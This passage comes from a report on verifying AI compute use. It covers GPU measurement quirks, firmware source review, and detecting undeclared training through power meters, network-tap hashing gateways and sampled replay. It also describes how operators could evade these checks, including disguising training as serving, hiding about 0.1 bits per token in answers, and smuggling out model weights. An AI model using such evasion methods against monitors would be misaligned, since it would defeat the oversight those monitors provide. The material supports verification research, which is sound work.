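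A third study, Bakita and Anderson's *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, found a more worrying problem for auditors when it examined MPS, Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among several programs. A program can read a register that, according to Nvidia's documentation, gives the number of the multiprocessor it is running on. Under MPS, every program's numbers started from zero, even when another program was reporting the same ones. Bakita and Anderson call these numbers "fake", and an Nvidia patent suggests that the GPU generates them separately for each program. If two programs each kept a different set of 40 multiprocessors busy, both could report numbers 0 to 39, and an auditor who counted distinct numbers would find 40 busy multiprocessors instead of 80.

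MPS can also make an honest operator look bad. In one experiment, two programs that were each allowed half of the GPU got stuck on the same half while the other half sat idle. An allocation log would show the GPU as fully in use.

Huerta and Cruz (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, timed short sequences of instructions by reading the chip's clock before and after each one. They wrote the sequences in the GPU's own machine language, for which Nvidia provides no official tool. The same pair of instructions took five, six or seven cycles, depending on whether two of the registers had odd or even numbers, which showed that the registers sit in separate banks and that some combinations cause delays. From many such tests they built a simulator, whose predicted running times differed from those of a real RTX A6000 by 13.98 per cent on average. That would be accurate enough to expose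 a claim that was wrong by a factor of two. They describe some parts of the design, such as how the chip fetches its next instruction, only as "plausible".

Timing studies of new chips appear fairly quickly. Within months of the first Blackwell cards, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared the RTX 5080, a Blackwell gaming card, with the H100, a data-center chip. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured Blackwell's new tensor memory and its 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic, and found limits on resources and memory bandwidth that Nvidia doesn't document. An auditor could use tests like these to check the peak rate in the hardware formula for FLOP.

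According to *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026), Nvidia doesn't disclose which processors it has disabled on a particular chip because of manufacturing defects, or which part of the memory each processor is closest to. It also doesn't explain why some multiprocessors silently switch off in MIG mode, which divides a GPU into fixed partitions. An A100 normally has 108 multiprocessors, but its largest MIG partition has only 98. An auditor who didn't know this would overstate the chip's peak rate in MIG mode by 10 per cent.

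These studies are evidence against the second premise of the argument from closed instruments, that checking an instrument requires its documentation or source code. The researchers checked several instruments and found that one reported invented numbers. But they relied heavily on what Nvidia had already published, especially the headers and the open kernel driver, and would have made much less progress with a vendor that published neither.

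### From reviewed source to the running binary

Suppose Nvidia lets an auditor read all the source code of GSP-RM, the closed program that manages its GPUs, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. This is evidence about the GPUs in a data centre only if the binary they run was built from that source. Showing that it was is called establishing **binary equivalence**.

The obvious way is to build the program again and compare the results. That needs a **reproducible build**, in which the same source, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file, bit for bit. The auditor would take these steps:

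1. Get the source, the compiler and the build instructions from the vendor.
2. Build the program on a computer that the vendor doesn't control.
3. Set aside the vendor's signature, which the auditor can't recreate without the vendor's secret key.
4. Compare the rest with the released file.
5. Use attestation to confirm that the GPUs have loaded the released file.

Software often fails at step 4 for innocent reasons. Many build tools insert the date and time, the name of a folder on the engineer's computer, or a random identifier. Others process files in whatever order the disk returns them. The auditor has to explain every difference, and an attacker could hide a small change among hundreds of harmless ones. Vendors can remove these sources of variation, but they usually have to plan for this in advance.

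A matching build also doesn't rule out a compromised compiler. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it builds while its own source looks clean. An auditor who accepts the compiler as a binary from the vendor is exposed to this attack.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

Britain tried large-scale source code review with Huawei, whose equipment its telephone companies were using. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes the centre as a facility in Banbury that belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary. It opened in 2010. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, but they held British security clearances and worked to priorities set by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency. The staff had Huawei's source code on site. The oversight board,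 led by the head of the NCSC, reported every year on whether the arrangement was working.

The centre was good at finding faults. In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering (quoted in Skadden, 2019), but didn't believe Chinese state interference had caused them. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. If someone discovered a flaw in one version, Huawei would have had to find and replace every affected copy.

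It was much harder to show that the installed binaries matched the source code the centre held. The NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have repeatable builds, so that the centre could "routinely show equivalence" between the two, according to Capacity Media. For years the centre couldn't do this because Huawei was using old build tools that their makers no longer supported, some of which gave different results each time. Huawei also kept poor track of which version of each component went into a product. The centre's engineers could therefore spend months reviewing code without being able to show that British networks were running it. Partly for this reason, the board said in 2019 that it could offer only "limited assurance" about the risks, as Li and Soo reported.

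The next year's report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and Converge Digest quotes the board as having seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned improvements. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on binary equivalence that met its expectations. Equivalence shows which source code a binary came from but not whether that code is good, and the same summary said that the quality of Huawei's software had not improved overall during 2020.

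By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions were about to force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and the NCSC no longer thought it could vouch for the resulting products.

An auditor of AI chips would rarely have a vendor-funded centre, cleared staff, source code on site and a government that could shut the vendor out of the market, as the auditors of Huawei's equipment in Britain did. But the auditor would have fewer builds to check. Huawei had many products in British networks, each with its own builds, while a cluster of 10,000 H100s can run a single firmware version. Matching that version's binary to its source code would cover every chip in the cluster until the next update. Nvidia also writes both the firmware and the driver, so it could give an auditor most of the relevant code.

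### Paid firmware reviews under S.A.F.E.

Cloud companies face a similar problem with the equipment they buy, and have set up a scheme that requires less of vendors. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme. It is designed to let a vendor have its firmware reviewed once instead of separately for every large customer. *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs among the devices the programme is intended for.

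The vendor chooses a security firm from an approved list, pays it and gives it access. According to NCC Group, one of these firms, each review starts with a threat model, which sets out the attacks that matter for the device, and ends with a short-form report for publication. The firm can review later changes without starting again, which is a sensible way to handle new releases as long as the vendor keeps paying. The full report normally stays confidential, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026). IOActive also offers a wider review that covers physical attacks on the chip, and says this review should ideally include the chip's design code.

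The short-form report is signed and gives the firmware's version, its hash and any flaws left unfixed. An outside auditor can use the hash to check whether a GPU's attestation report refers to the same firmware. The hash doesn't show that the firmware matches the reviewed source code unless the reviewer also rebuilt the firmware from that source.

Microsoft presents the signature as a statement about the component's quality, but NCC Group says that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review and that the report only gives assurance that a review took place under a common standard. Auditors should rely on NCC Group's description. Reviewers also look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they might not flag firmware that miscounts active clock cycles but has no such weakness.

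Google and Microsoft lead the programme, and both design AI accelerators as well as buying them. In 2023 Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra, a security component for data-centre chips that Microsoft had developed with AMD, Google and Nvidia. The full 71-page report (NCC Group, 2023) is public, including the findings on Caliptra's read-only startup code. Caliptra was an easy case for publishing a full report because its source code is public anyway. The report also covers only the component that measures and attests to a chip's other firmware. A company can support the programme without submitting all its products, so an auditor who wants to rely on a review of an accelerator needs a report that names that accelerator and the firmware version it is running.

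### The H20 and the claim that a chip has no backdoor

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had allowed sales of the H20 to resume about two weeks earlier, CTV News notes. The regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature", according to TRT World. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Such a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

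Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow remote access or control. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company added that they shouldn't have one and argued against US proposals to require kill switches.

The regulator's claim was easier to prove because one working example would be enough, such as a recorded message that shuts down an H20 bought on the open market, or the part of the firmware that would respond to it. Other laboratories could then repeat the test. The regulator has published no such example, and its statement cites only unnamed experts.

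Nvidia has to defend a claim about everything the chip might ever do, which testing from outside can't establish. A backdoor could stay inactive until it received one particular 128-bit number, and a tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 5 × 10^21 years on average to find that number. Analyzing the machine code could work better because it might reveal the instruction that compares incoming data with a secret value. But the analyst would need to understand all the firmware, including the startup code fixed inside the chip, and know what the undocumented registers do.

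The best evidence Nvidia could offer is a source code review by people China trusts, followed by a build that matches the shipped binary and attestation that the chips in use are running it. This would not cover the silicon, where someone could add a flaw during fabrication. It would also not cover later updates, and Nvidia, which holds the signing key, could put a remote shutdown into one of them. An update would take effect only if the operator installed it, so Chinese companies could at least insist on a review first. A company concerned only about remote shutdown could more simply keep its servers off the internet and control everything that enters the building.

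The two sides were partly talking about different things. A GPU on a server with Nvidia's later Fleet Intelligence agent can be tracked in a sense, even if the chip has no backdoor. An auditor could test a claim only if it specified the function, the firmware version and the network connection. For example, the claim "Firmware version 595.80 never sends the chip's location over the network unless the operator has installed the agent" is still hard to confirm, but a reviewer would know where to look.

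### What licences and copyright law allow

The chip researchers described above mostly ran programs, read public documents and modified open-source code, which carries little legal risk. Reverse engineering a closed binary is riskier. Nvidia's driver licence forbids customers to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the software, so an operator that let an auditor do so could breach its contract.

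**United States.** Courts have accepted disassembly as fair use of copyrighted software when it was the only way to understand how a program worked, notably in *Sega v. Accolade* in 1992. But in *Bowers v. Baystate* in 2003, an appeals court enforced a licence that prohibited reverse engineering. A separate law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if nobody copies anything. Decrypting an encrypted firmware file might break such a lock, though opening an unencrypted one probably doesn't.

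Section 1201 has an exemption for good-faith security research, which the government reviews every three years and last renewed in October 2024. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator, and must avoid harming the public. The exemption covers testing for security flaws. That description fits an auditor who suspects a backdoor fairly well, but it might not fit one who only wants to know how the firmware averages its power readings, unless a false reading counts as a security flaw. The exemption also does not protect the researcher from a claim for breach of contract.

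**European Union.** The 2009 Software Directive permits more testing but restricts decompilation more tightly. Anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and a licence term that forbids this has no effect. This should cover most experiments like those Yang and colleagues ran on the power sensor.

Decompilation is allowed without the vendor's permission only if it is indispensable for making an independently written program work with the original. The person doing it must decompile only the necessary parts and generally can't use the results for anything else. An auditor writing an independent monitoring tool could perhaps rely on this exception, but checking whether Nvidia's own tool reports accurately is a different purpose. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may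 also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, within any specific limits the contract sets. An operator that has already found a faulty reading could use that ruling to look for the cause. It is much less clear that an auditor could use it to search for errors nobody has noticed.

American and European law both give more freedom to someone with the operator's consent than to an outsider acting alone, so an auditor should get that consent in writing before starting work. Neither the American exemption nor the European exceptions require a vendor to hand over source code. Getting it requires an agreement or an official power to demand it.

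## Power meters and network taps outside the chip

An auditor who can't get the vendor's source code can bring instruments that the vendor didn't make. An auditor who buys a power meter has its specifications, can test it in a laboratory and can compare it with a meter from another maker. The same is true of a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The argument from closed instruments doesn't cover these devices, because it applies only to readings from something like an Nvidia counter, which only Nvidia can explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats taps and meters as two of six possible layers of verification, alongside security features in the chips and three layers that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The main attraction of taps and meters is that inspectors could add them to existing clusters, even where nobody trusts the chips.

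### What a power meter shows

A meter on a data centre's supply cable records how much electricity the building uses and when. A reading near the maximum is strong evidence that most of the chips are working, and a reading near the idle level rules out a large job. In the earlier example of 16,384 H100s, a meter accurate to 1 per cent could be off by about as much power as 164 chips use at full load. Estimating how much power the declared jobs should have used is harder. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, partly because it depends on how efficiently a job could have run.

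Changes in power use over time can also suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, exchange their results and start again. They use more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, in which power use across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts at a time.

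Serving users produces a different power pattern. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs shifting rapidly between processing a prompt, generating the answer at lower power, and waiting for work. Requests arrive at irregular times, so these shifts have no steady rhythm.

### Telling training from serving

Two recent studies tried to detect training from these patterns, at opposite ends of the power supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200. They recorded the chip while it trained and ran 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and under 25 other conditions, including idle. They tested a classifier on models it had not been trained on.

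In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue that inspectors will rarely get that close to a GPU and are more likely to have a slow meter on a rack or on the building's supply. The team had no measurements from a large facility, so they tested their detector on simulated data.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the meter | Supply cables of one GPU | Supply to a whole facility |
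| Readings per second | 10 million | At least 2 |
| One observation | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Hardware | One H200 | None (simulation) |
| Result without disguise | 97% of recordings sorted correctly into training, serving and other work | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Result against the hardest disguise | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Up to 73% of observations missed, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day |
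| Cost of disguise | Training 28–69% slower, depending on the disguise and the model | 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model |

The GPU probe relies heavily on one step in training, when the GPU updates the model's parameters in memory. Memory speed probably limits this step, which would explain why power briefly dips. A GPU that only runs a finished model never performs this step. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, but an auditor taking five-second samples of an unknown job couldn't guarantee that. Their probe also registers only changes in current, so it can suggest what kind of job is running, but the auditor would need an ordinary meter to measure how much electricity the job uses.

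Gargiulo and Kulp trained their classifier on three ways of disguising training as serving and tested it on a fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, and the remaining one between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. They then wrote a rule aimed at that disguise, which raised the rate to 98 per cent or more. This shows that a detector can be improved to catch a known disguise, but the lower range is the better guide to how well it would catch one nobody has tried yet. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that new disguises are a bigger problem than new models.

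These results still compare well with those from the chip's own readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used such readings and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, detected only 42.6 per cent of training in its hardest case. An operator could also feed that kind of detector fake readings, whereas to fool an external probe the operator has to change the work the chip does, which takes extra time.

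These results all come from one GPU, while large training runs use thousands. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues the work, also on an H200, and its recordings include training hidden in workloads declared as serving.

Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for the once-a-second rhythm. That rhythm drifts because every step of a training run waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip can slow the whole run for hours. A detector tuned to a fixed frequency then loses the signal, and an operator could hide 88 per cent of observations from it without slowing training at all. The team instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes.

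If 1 per cent of five-minute observations gave a false alarm, an honest operator would face about three a day. The figure for a whole day, which assumes a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent per run, is therefore more useful. Scher and Thiergart had thought an operator could probably smooth out sudden, synchronised power changes with little overhead. Kimpson and colleagues found that hiding the regular rhythm takes a lot of extra computing, though their estimate of how much comes from small-scale training.

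Their simulation leaves three reasons for caution:

- The detector responds to a regular cycle, not to training as such, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.
- The main job in the simulated facility takes 90 per cent of the power available for AI work. The simulation also includes small training and fine-tuning jobs, which share the other 10 per cent whether or not the operator is cheating. A secret run on 8 per cent of a cluster, as in the earlier example, would look more like one of these small jobs.
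- The standard set-up assumes that the power swings reach the meter unchanged. But swings of this size strain the electricity grid, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) notes that industry reports already describe ways to reduce them. An honest operator could weaken the signal just by being a considerate customer of its power company.

Even a perfect detector would show only that a cluster was training a model. It couldn't identify the model or the customer, or determine whether the run was the one the operator had declared.

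### Reading the network traffic

Auditors can also use traffic between chips to tell training from serving. Copies of a finished model can answer different users independently, but the chips in a training run have to share their results constantly. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which would hamper training more than serving. They think well-designed limits could be hard to get around, but warn that advances in training over slower connections may make them ineffective.

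*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes classifying work from measurements in network switches as well as chips. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which reports data from a working cluster, shows why this could be difficult. The switch counters combined the traffic of a large group of servers, so the researchers couldn't assign it to individual jobs. Each reading also covered 60 seconds, which smoothed out bursts lasting less than a second. The operator controls the switches, so an auditor who distrusts the operator would need separate equipment.

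A tap can copy the traffic itself, which contains much more information than a counter records. The traffic includes customers' questions, the model's answers and perhaps the model, and an operator will not want to show any of these to an auditor.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to record this traffic without revealing it. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world has to pass through a gateway device. The gateway sends the auditor a hash of the traffic, and the operator keeps the readable version, or plaintext, in case the auditor asks about it later. The process has seven steps:

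1. A user's request arrives in encrypted form. The operator's equipment decrypts it as usual and passes it to the gateway, which sits just before the internal network. Answers take the same route in the other direction.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that a sender can choose freely, and sends packets on according to a fixed schedule. Otherwise the operator could hide messages in those choices or in the timing.
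3. Some of the replacement values have to be random, and neither side should control them. A device from each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.
4. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups of an agreed size. Only the hashes go to the auditor, over a separate optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the light. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
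6. The operator stores the plaintext, with a list of which requests and answers belong to which hash.
7. Later, the auditor picks a hash. The operator sends the matching plaintext to a guarded verification facility, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hash. The auditor learns the result but doesn't see the text.

Suppose each packet carries one token of an answer and each hash covers 150 packets. If the model gives a 120-token answer and then a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The other 40 tokens go into the next hash. To respond to a challenge to the first hash, the operator has to produce both requests and both answers.

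The splitter makes the arrangement acceptable to both sides. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused so that light from one also enters the other. It has no chip or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The operator also controls the timing of the hashes, to prevent the auditor's equipment from using it to leak secrets, and the auditor uses another splitter to check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. Each side relies on its own processors and checks the output of the other's.

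Hashing packets in groups that are too small could expose their contents. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and identify the token behind every hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for bitcoin mining could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this guessing.

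### Storage, cost and declared gaps

To estimate the storage needed, Cankaya and colleagues assume a cluster of 100,000 Hopper-generation GPUs that serves users at full speed all year. At 2,000 tokens per second each, the GPUs produce 2 × 10^8 tokens per second. Each token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead.

| | Kept by | Amount in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext of the answers | Operator | 1,260 petabytes |
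| Hashes, one per token | Auditor | 200 petabytes |

Storing the plaintext would take about €22.5 million in disks, or €225 per GPU, at €500 for a 28-terabyte disk. The paper estimates that this is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. This excludes the machines to run the disks and any spare copies. But the assumptions about traffic are deliberately wasteful. Hashing 150 packets at a time, for instance, would cut the auditor's share from 200 petabytes to about 1.3 petabytes.

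The design also assumes that guards or sensors ensure the gateway is the only way out of the building, and that most of the traffic is answers to outside customers. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared computing from leaving the data centre, since a secretly trained model is of little use if it can never leave. It doesn't directly prevent the computing itself, and it doesn't limit what secret instructions could enter, because users' requests can contain anything.

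The largest gap is in the answers themselves. When the verification facility re-runs a job, tiny differences in the arithmetic can change some tokens, so it has to tolerate small deviations. An operator could hide information in them. With the best checks the team cites, about 0.1 bits per token could still go unnoticed. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs:

200,000 × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

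At that rate, a cheating operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the whole cluster is serving at full speed and the operator controls all its output. An operator that disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day. The remedy for the faster leak is to make re-runs exact, which the next section discusses.

Some secret work might produce only a very small result, such as the answer to one important question. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a gateway can't reliably stop this, and that an auditor also has to check how busy the chips were. A power meter could provide some of the evidence for that check. If the declared jobs explain only half of the electricity used, the auditor knows to look further even when every hash matches.

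### A system with no mutually trusted chip

The gateway is part of a larger plan that its lead designer, Cankaya, sets out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). The paper is a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya wants a system that two hostile states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

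Cankaya advises against the alternative of designing a single chip that both states trust, because nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have built a backdoor into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture, and even an electron microscope would have trouble finding it. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

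Cankaya proposes checking the auditor's challenges in a room with at least three separate sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each set does the same calculation on the same data, and a result leaves the room only if all the sets agree. The operator and the auditor still have to trust the splitters and other simple optical parts, but both can inspect them.

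With this arrangement, the Chinese inspector in Texas from the earlier example would not need to trust Nvidia's signature, and neither side would need the GPU firmware's source code. However, each side would need machines it can trust, which Cankaya concedes is also difficult.

### Where closed technology returns

Taps at the edge of a cluster reveal little about what happens inside it. A tap on the NVLink connections inside a rack would have to handle an enormous amount of data in a format that Nvidia controls. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would intercept data passing between chips, but they say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware close to the chip.

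Cankaya would leave most links between chips unmonitored. They carry much more data than the outside links, any delay would slow the work, and the numbers they carry are hard to interpret without a record of the job. For serving, the monitored boundary could enclose a few hundred chips, so that NVLink traffic stays inside and only requests, answers and files cross it. A training run on thousands of chips would need either a boundary around all of them or taps on the fast internal links, and those taps might copy only random samples. It's uncertain whether passive splitters work well enough on links that fast.

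A sizeable secret job could still fit within a small boundary. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500 H100s could do about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, nearly half the estimated compute for training DeepSeek-V3. If the job ran entirely within the boundary, the taps might record little more than training data going in and a model coming out. The auditor would then have to rely on challenges to that traffic, or on a power meter, to notice the job.

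Encryption inside the data centre is easier to deal with if the operator holds the keys. The gateway hashes the encrypted traffic, and the operator stores the keys with the plaintext so that the verification facility can decrypt the traffic later. But under confidential computing, the operator can't read its customers' work, so it may have no plaintext to store. The auditor would then need each customer to keep records and respond to challenges, and a contract with the operator alone can't guarantee that.

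The auditor also has to interpret what the instruments record. A matching hash proves that the operator kept the right data, but the operator's description of the data may still be false. To test the description, the auditor has to re-run the work and reproduce how a closed chip and its libraries round numbers. Power readings are easier to interpret, because the auditor can buy the same model of GPU and record its power draw on known jobs. The auditor would probably have to repeat these recordings for each new generation, and perhaps after firmware updates that change how the chip manages power.

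### Objections to meters and taps

**Guarding the building.** A network tap cannot catch data that leaves by another route, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent along the power cables, so somebody has to watch the building, check who enters and inspect the wiring. Cankaya treats this as a condition of the whole system but argues that the guarding need not be perfect. Sensors, filters and deliberate radio noise only have to keep secret communication below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take roughly 250 years to send out. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret also has to avoid being caught even once. This argument is good for stolen or secretly trained models but weaker for short messages, which could still get out at that rate.

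The room with the auditor's machines needs much stricter protection. Those machines handle the operator's secrets directly, so even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks, which are easier to guard than a data centre.

Meters and taps can't reveal a cluster that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude this problem from their design, so it has to be solved another way, such as by tracking chips.

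**Resistance from operators.** A company may dislike having a rival government's equipment on its cables, however little that equipment reveals. Cankaya replies that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, and that both sides can check what the equipment sends out. Operators may object more seriously to storing data, because answering challenges might require them to keep a year of their customers' conversations, including some they had promised to delete. Cankaya would let operators regenerate data instead of storing it, but they would still need the original requests.

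A hash that doesn't match might indicate cheating, a software fault or a memory error. Excusing every mismatch makes cheating safer, but the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every one as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate the others. The draft doesn't specify the details of that procedure.

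The design by Cankaya and colleagues has not had a full-scale trial, and they say it still needs to be tested in practice. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single fast link at the edge of a data centre carries around 2,500 times as much. They argue that the individual parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt, and researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. But the exchange was monitoring its own network, and no government was trying to defeat the taps. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around external devices until much more research is done.

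Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration within a few months, perhaps with one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. The demonstration would test the electronics, but guarding a building full of another party's chips would need a separate trial.

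## Re-running a sample of the declared work

Even when every hash from a network tap matches, the auditor still has to test the operator's description of the data. It can do so by rerunning some of the declared work on trusted machines and comparing the results, a method researchers call replay.

### From commitment to verdict

For a model that answers users' questions, replay follows the same steps as a challenge to a network tap's hashes. The auditor picks some of the operator's hashed records at random, and a closed facility repeats the work and releases only the verdict. To make this possible, the operator has to record the request, the answer, the versions of the model and software, and the seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices in the answer.

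For a training run, the records are the batches of training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals. The facility starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Cankaya treats a missing record as an outright failure, whereas a result that doesn't match only starts an investigation.

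Checking an answer is faster than writing it. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The auditor already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

### The odds of catching a false declaration

If a share f of the declared pieces of work is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

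**1 − (1 − f)^n**

If the operator falsified a fraction f of the pieces, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a genuine one, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)^n. With f = 1 per cent and n = 300, the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the operator.

| Pieces checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
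| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of pieces hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion answers as for a million. But the formula holds only under certain conditions:

- The operator commits to all the records before it learns which ones the auditor will check.
- The operator can neither predict nor influence the choice.
- A check always exposes a false piece. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks give a 78 per cent chance.
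- The pieces are of similar size. Otherwise the operator could put all its false work into one enormous job, which the sample would probably miss.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that AI companies could use to check their own servers for model theft. The scheme makes similar assumptions, requiring a log that nobody can alter unnoticed and a private way of choosing what to check.

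Some cheating could go undetected even if the sample is clean. On the earlier cluster of 16,384 H100s, 1 per cent of the chip-hours in 90 days could supply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, or around 15 per cent of the estimated compute for training DeepSeek-V3.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging honest work, an honest operator has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. Replay is therefore useful only if honest reruns match almost every time, or if the auditor knows how much they normally differ.

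### Why an honest rerun can differ

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model does billions of such additions for every token. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, one rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large open model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

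Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, looked for the causes by running open models on rented Nvidia GPUs:

- **Batch size.** Servers process several users' requests together. The number of requests changes the shape of the matrices, and the software may then add the numbers in a different order.
- **Chip generation.** The order of the smallest sums is fixed in the silicon and varies between generations. An A100's tensor core, for example, adds eight products to a running total in one step. Two physical cards of the same model gave identical results.
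- **Library version.** Between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, the numbers inside the model changed by 1 to 5 per cent.
- **Races.** Some programs add partial results in whatever order they arrive, which can vary from run to run. Cankaya found this only in certain programs for models compressed to whole numbers.

Except where there were race conditions, repeated runs with the same setup gave bit-for-bit identical results. An auditor can therefore aim for an exact match if the operator records the chip model, the model weights, how it split the work across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

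For some number formats, the auditor would need the entire batch to repeat a result, not just the batch size. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching, tested an 8-bit setting whose results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. Those inputs might include other customers' requests.

### The order of additions inside cuBLAS

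Even with these records, the auditor needs to know the order in which the software added the numbers. The cuBLAS library sets this order for most matrix multiplications on Nvidia chips. It contains many small programs, or kernels, for the same multiplication, and its closed-source code picks one based on the shape of the matrices.

Missing documentation probably hinders an auditor most when re-running declared work. Suppose a rerun differs from the record in the fifth decimal place. The operator may have run the declared model with a kernel the auditor didn't expect, or it may have run a slightly different model. If the auditor accepts all differences of this size, the operator can hide false declarations among them, but accepting none will fail honest operators.

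Cankaya worked around much of this without Nvidia's source code. An interface in cuBLAS lets a program look up which kernel the library would use for a given shape. Cankaya catalogued the results for the shapes a model needs and found no obvious pattern in them. The catalogued kernels used only four different orders of addition.

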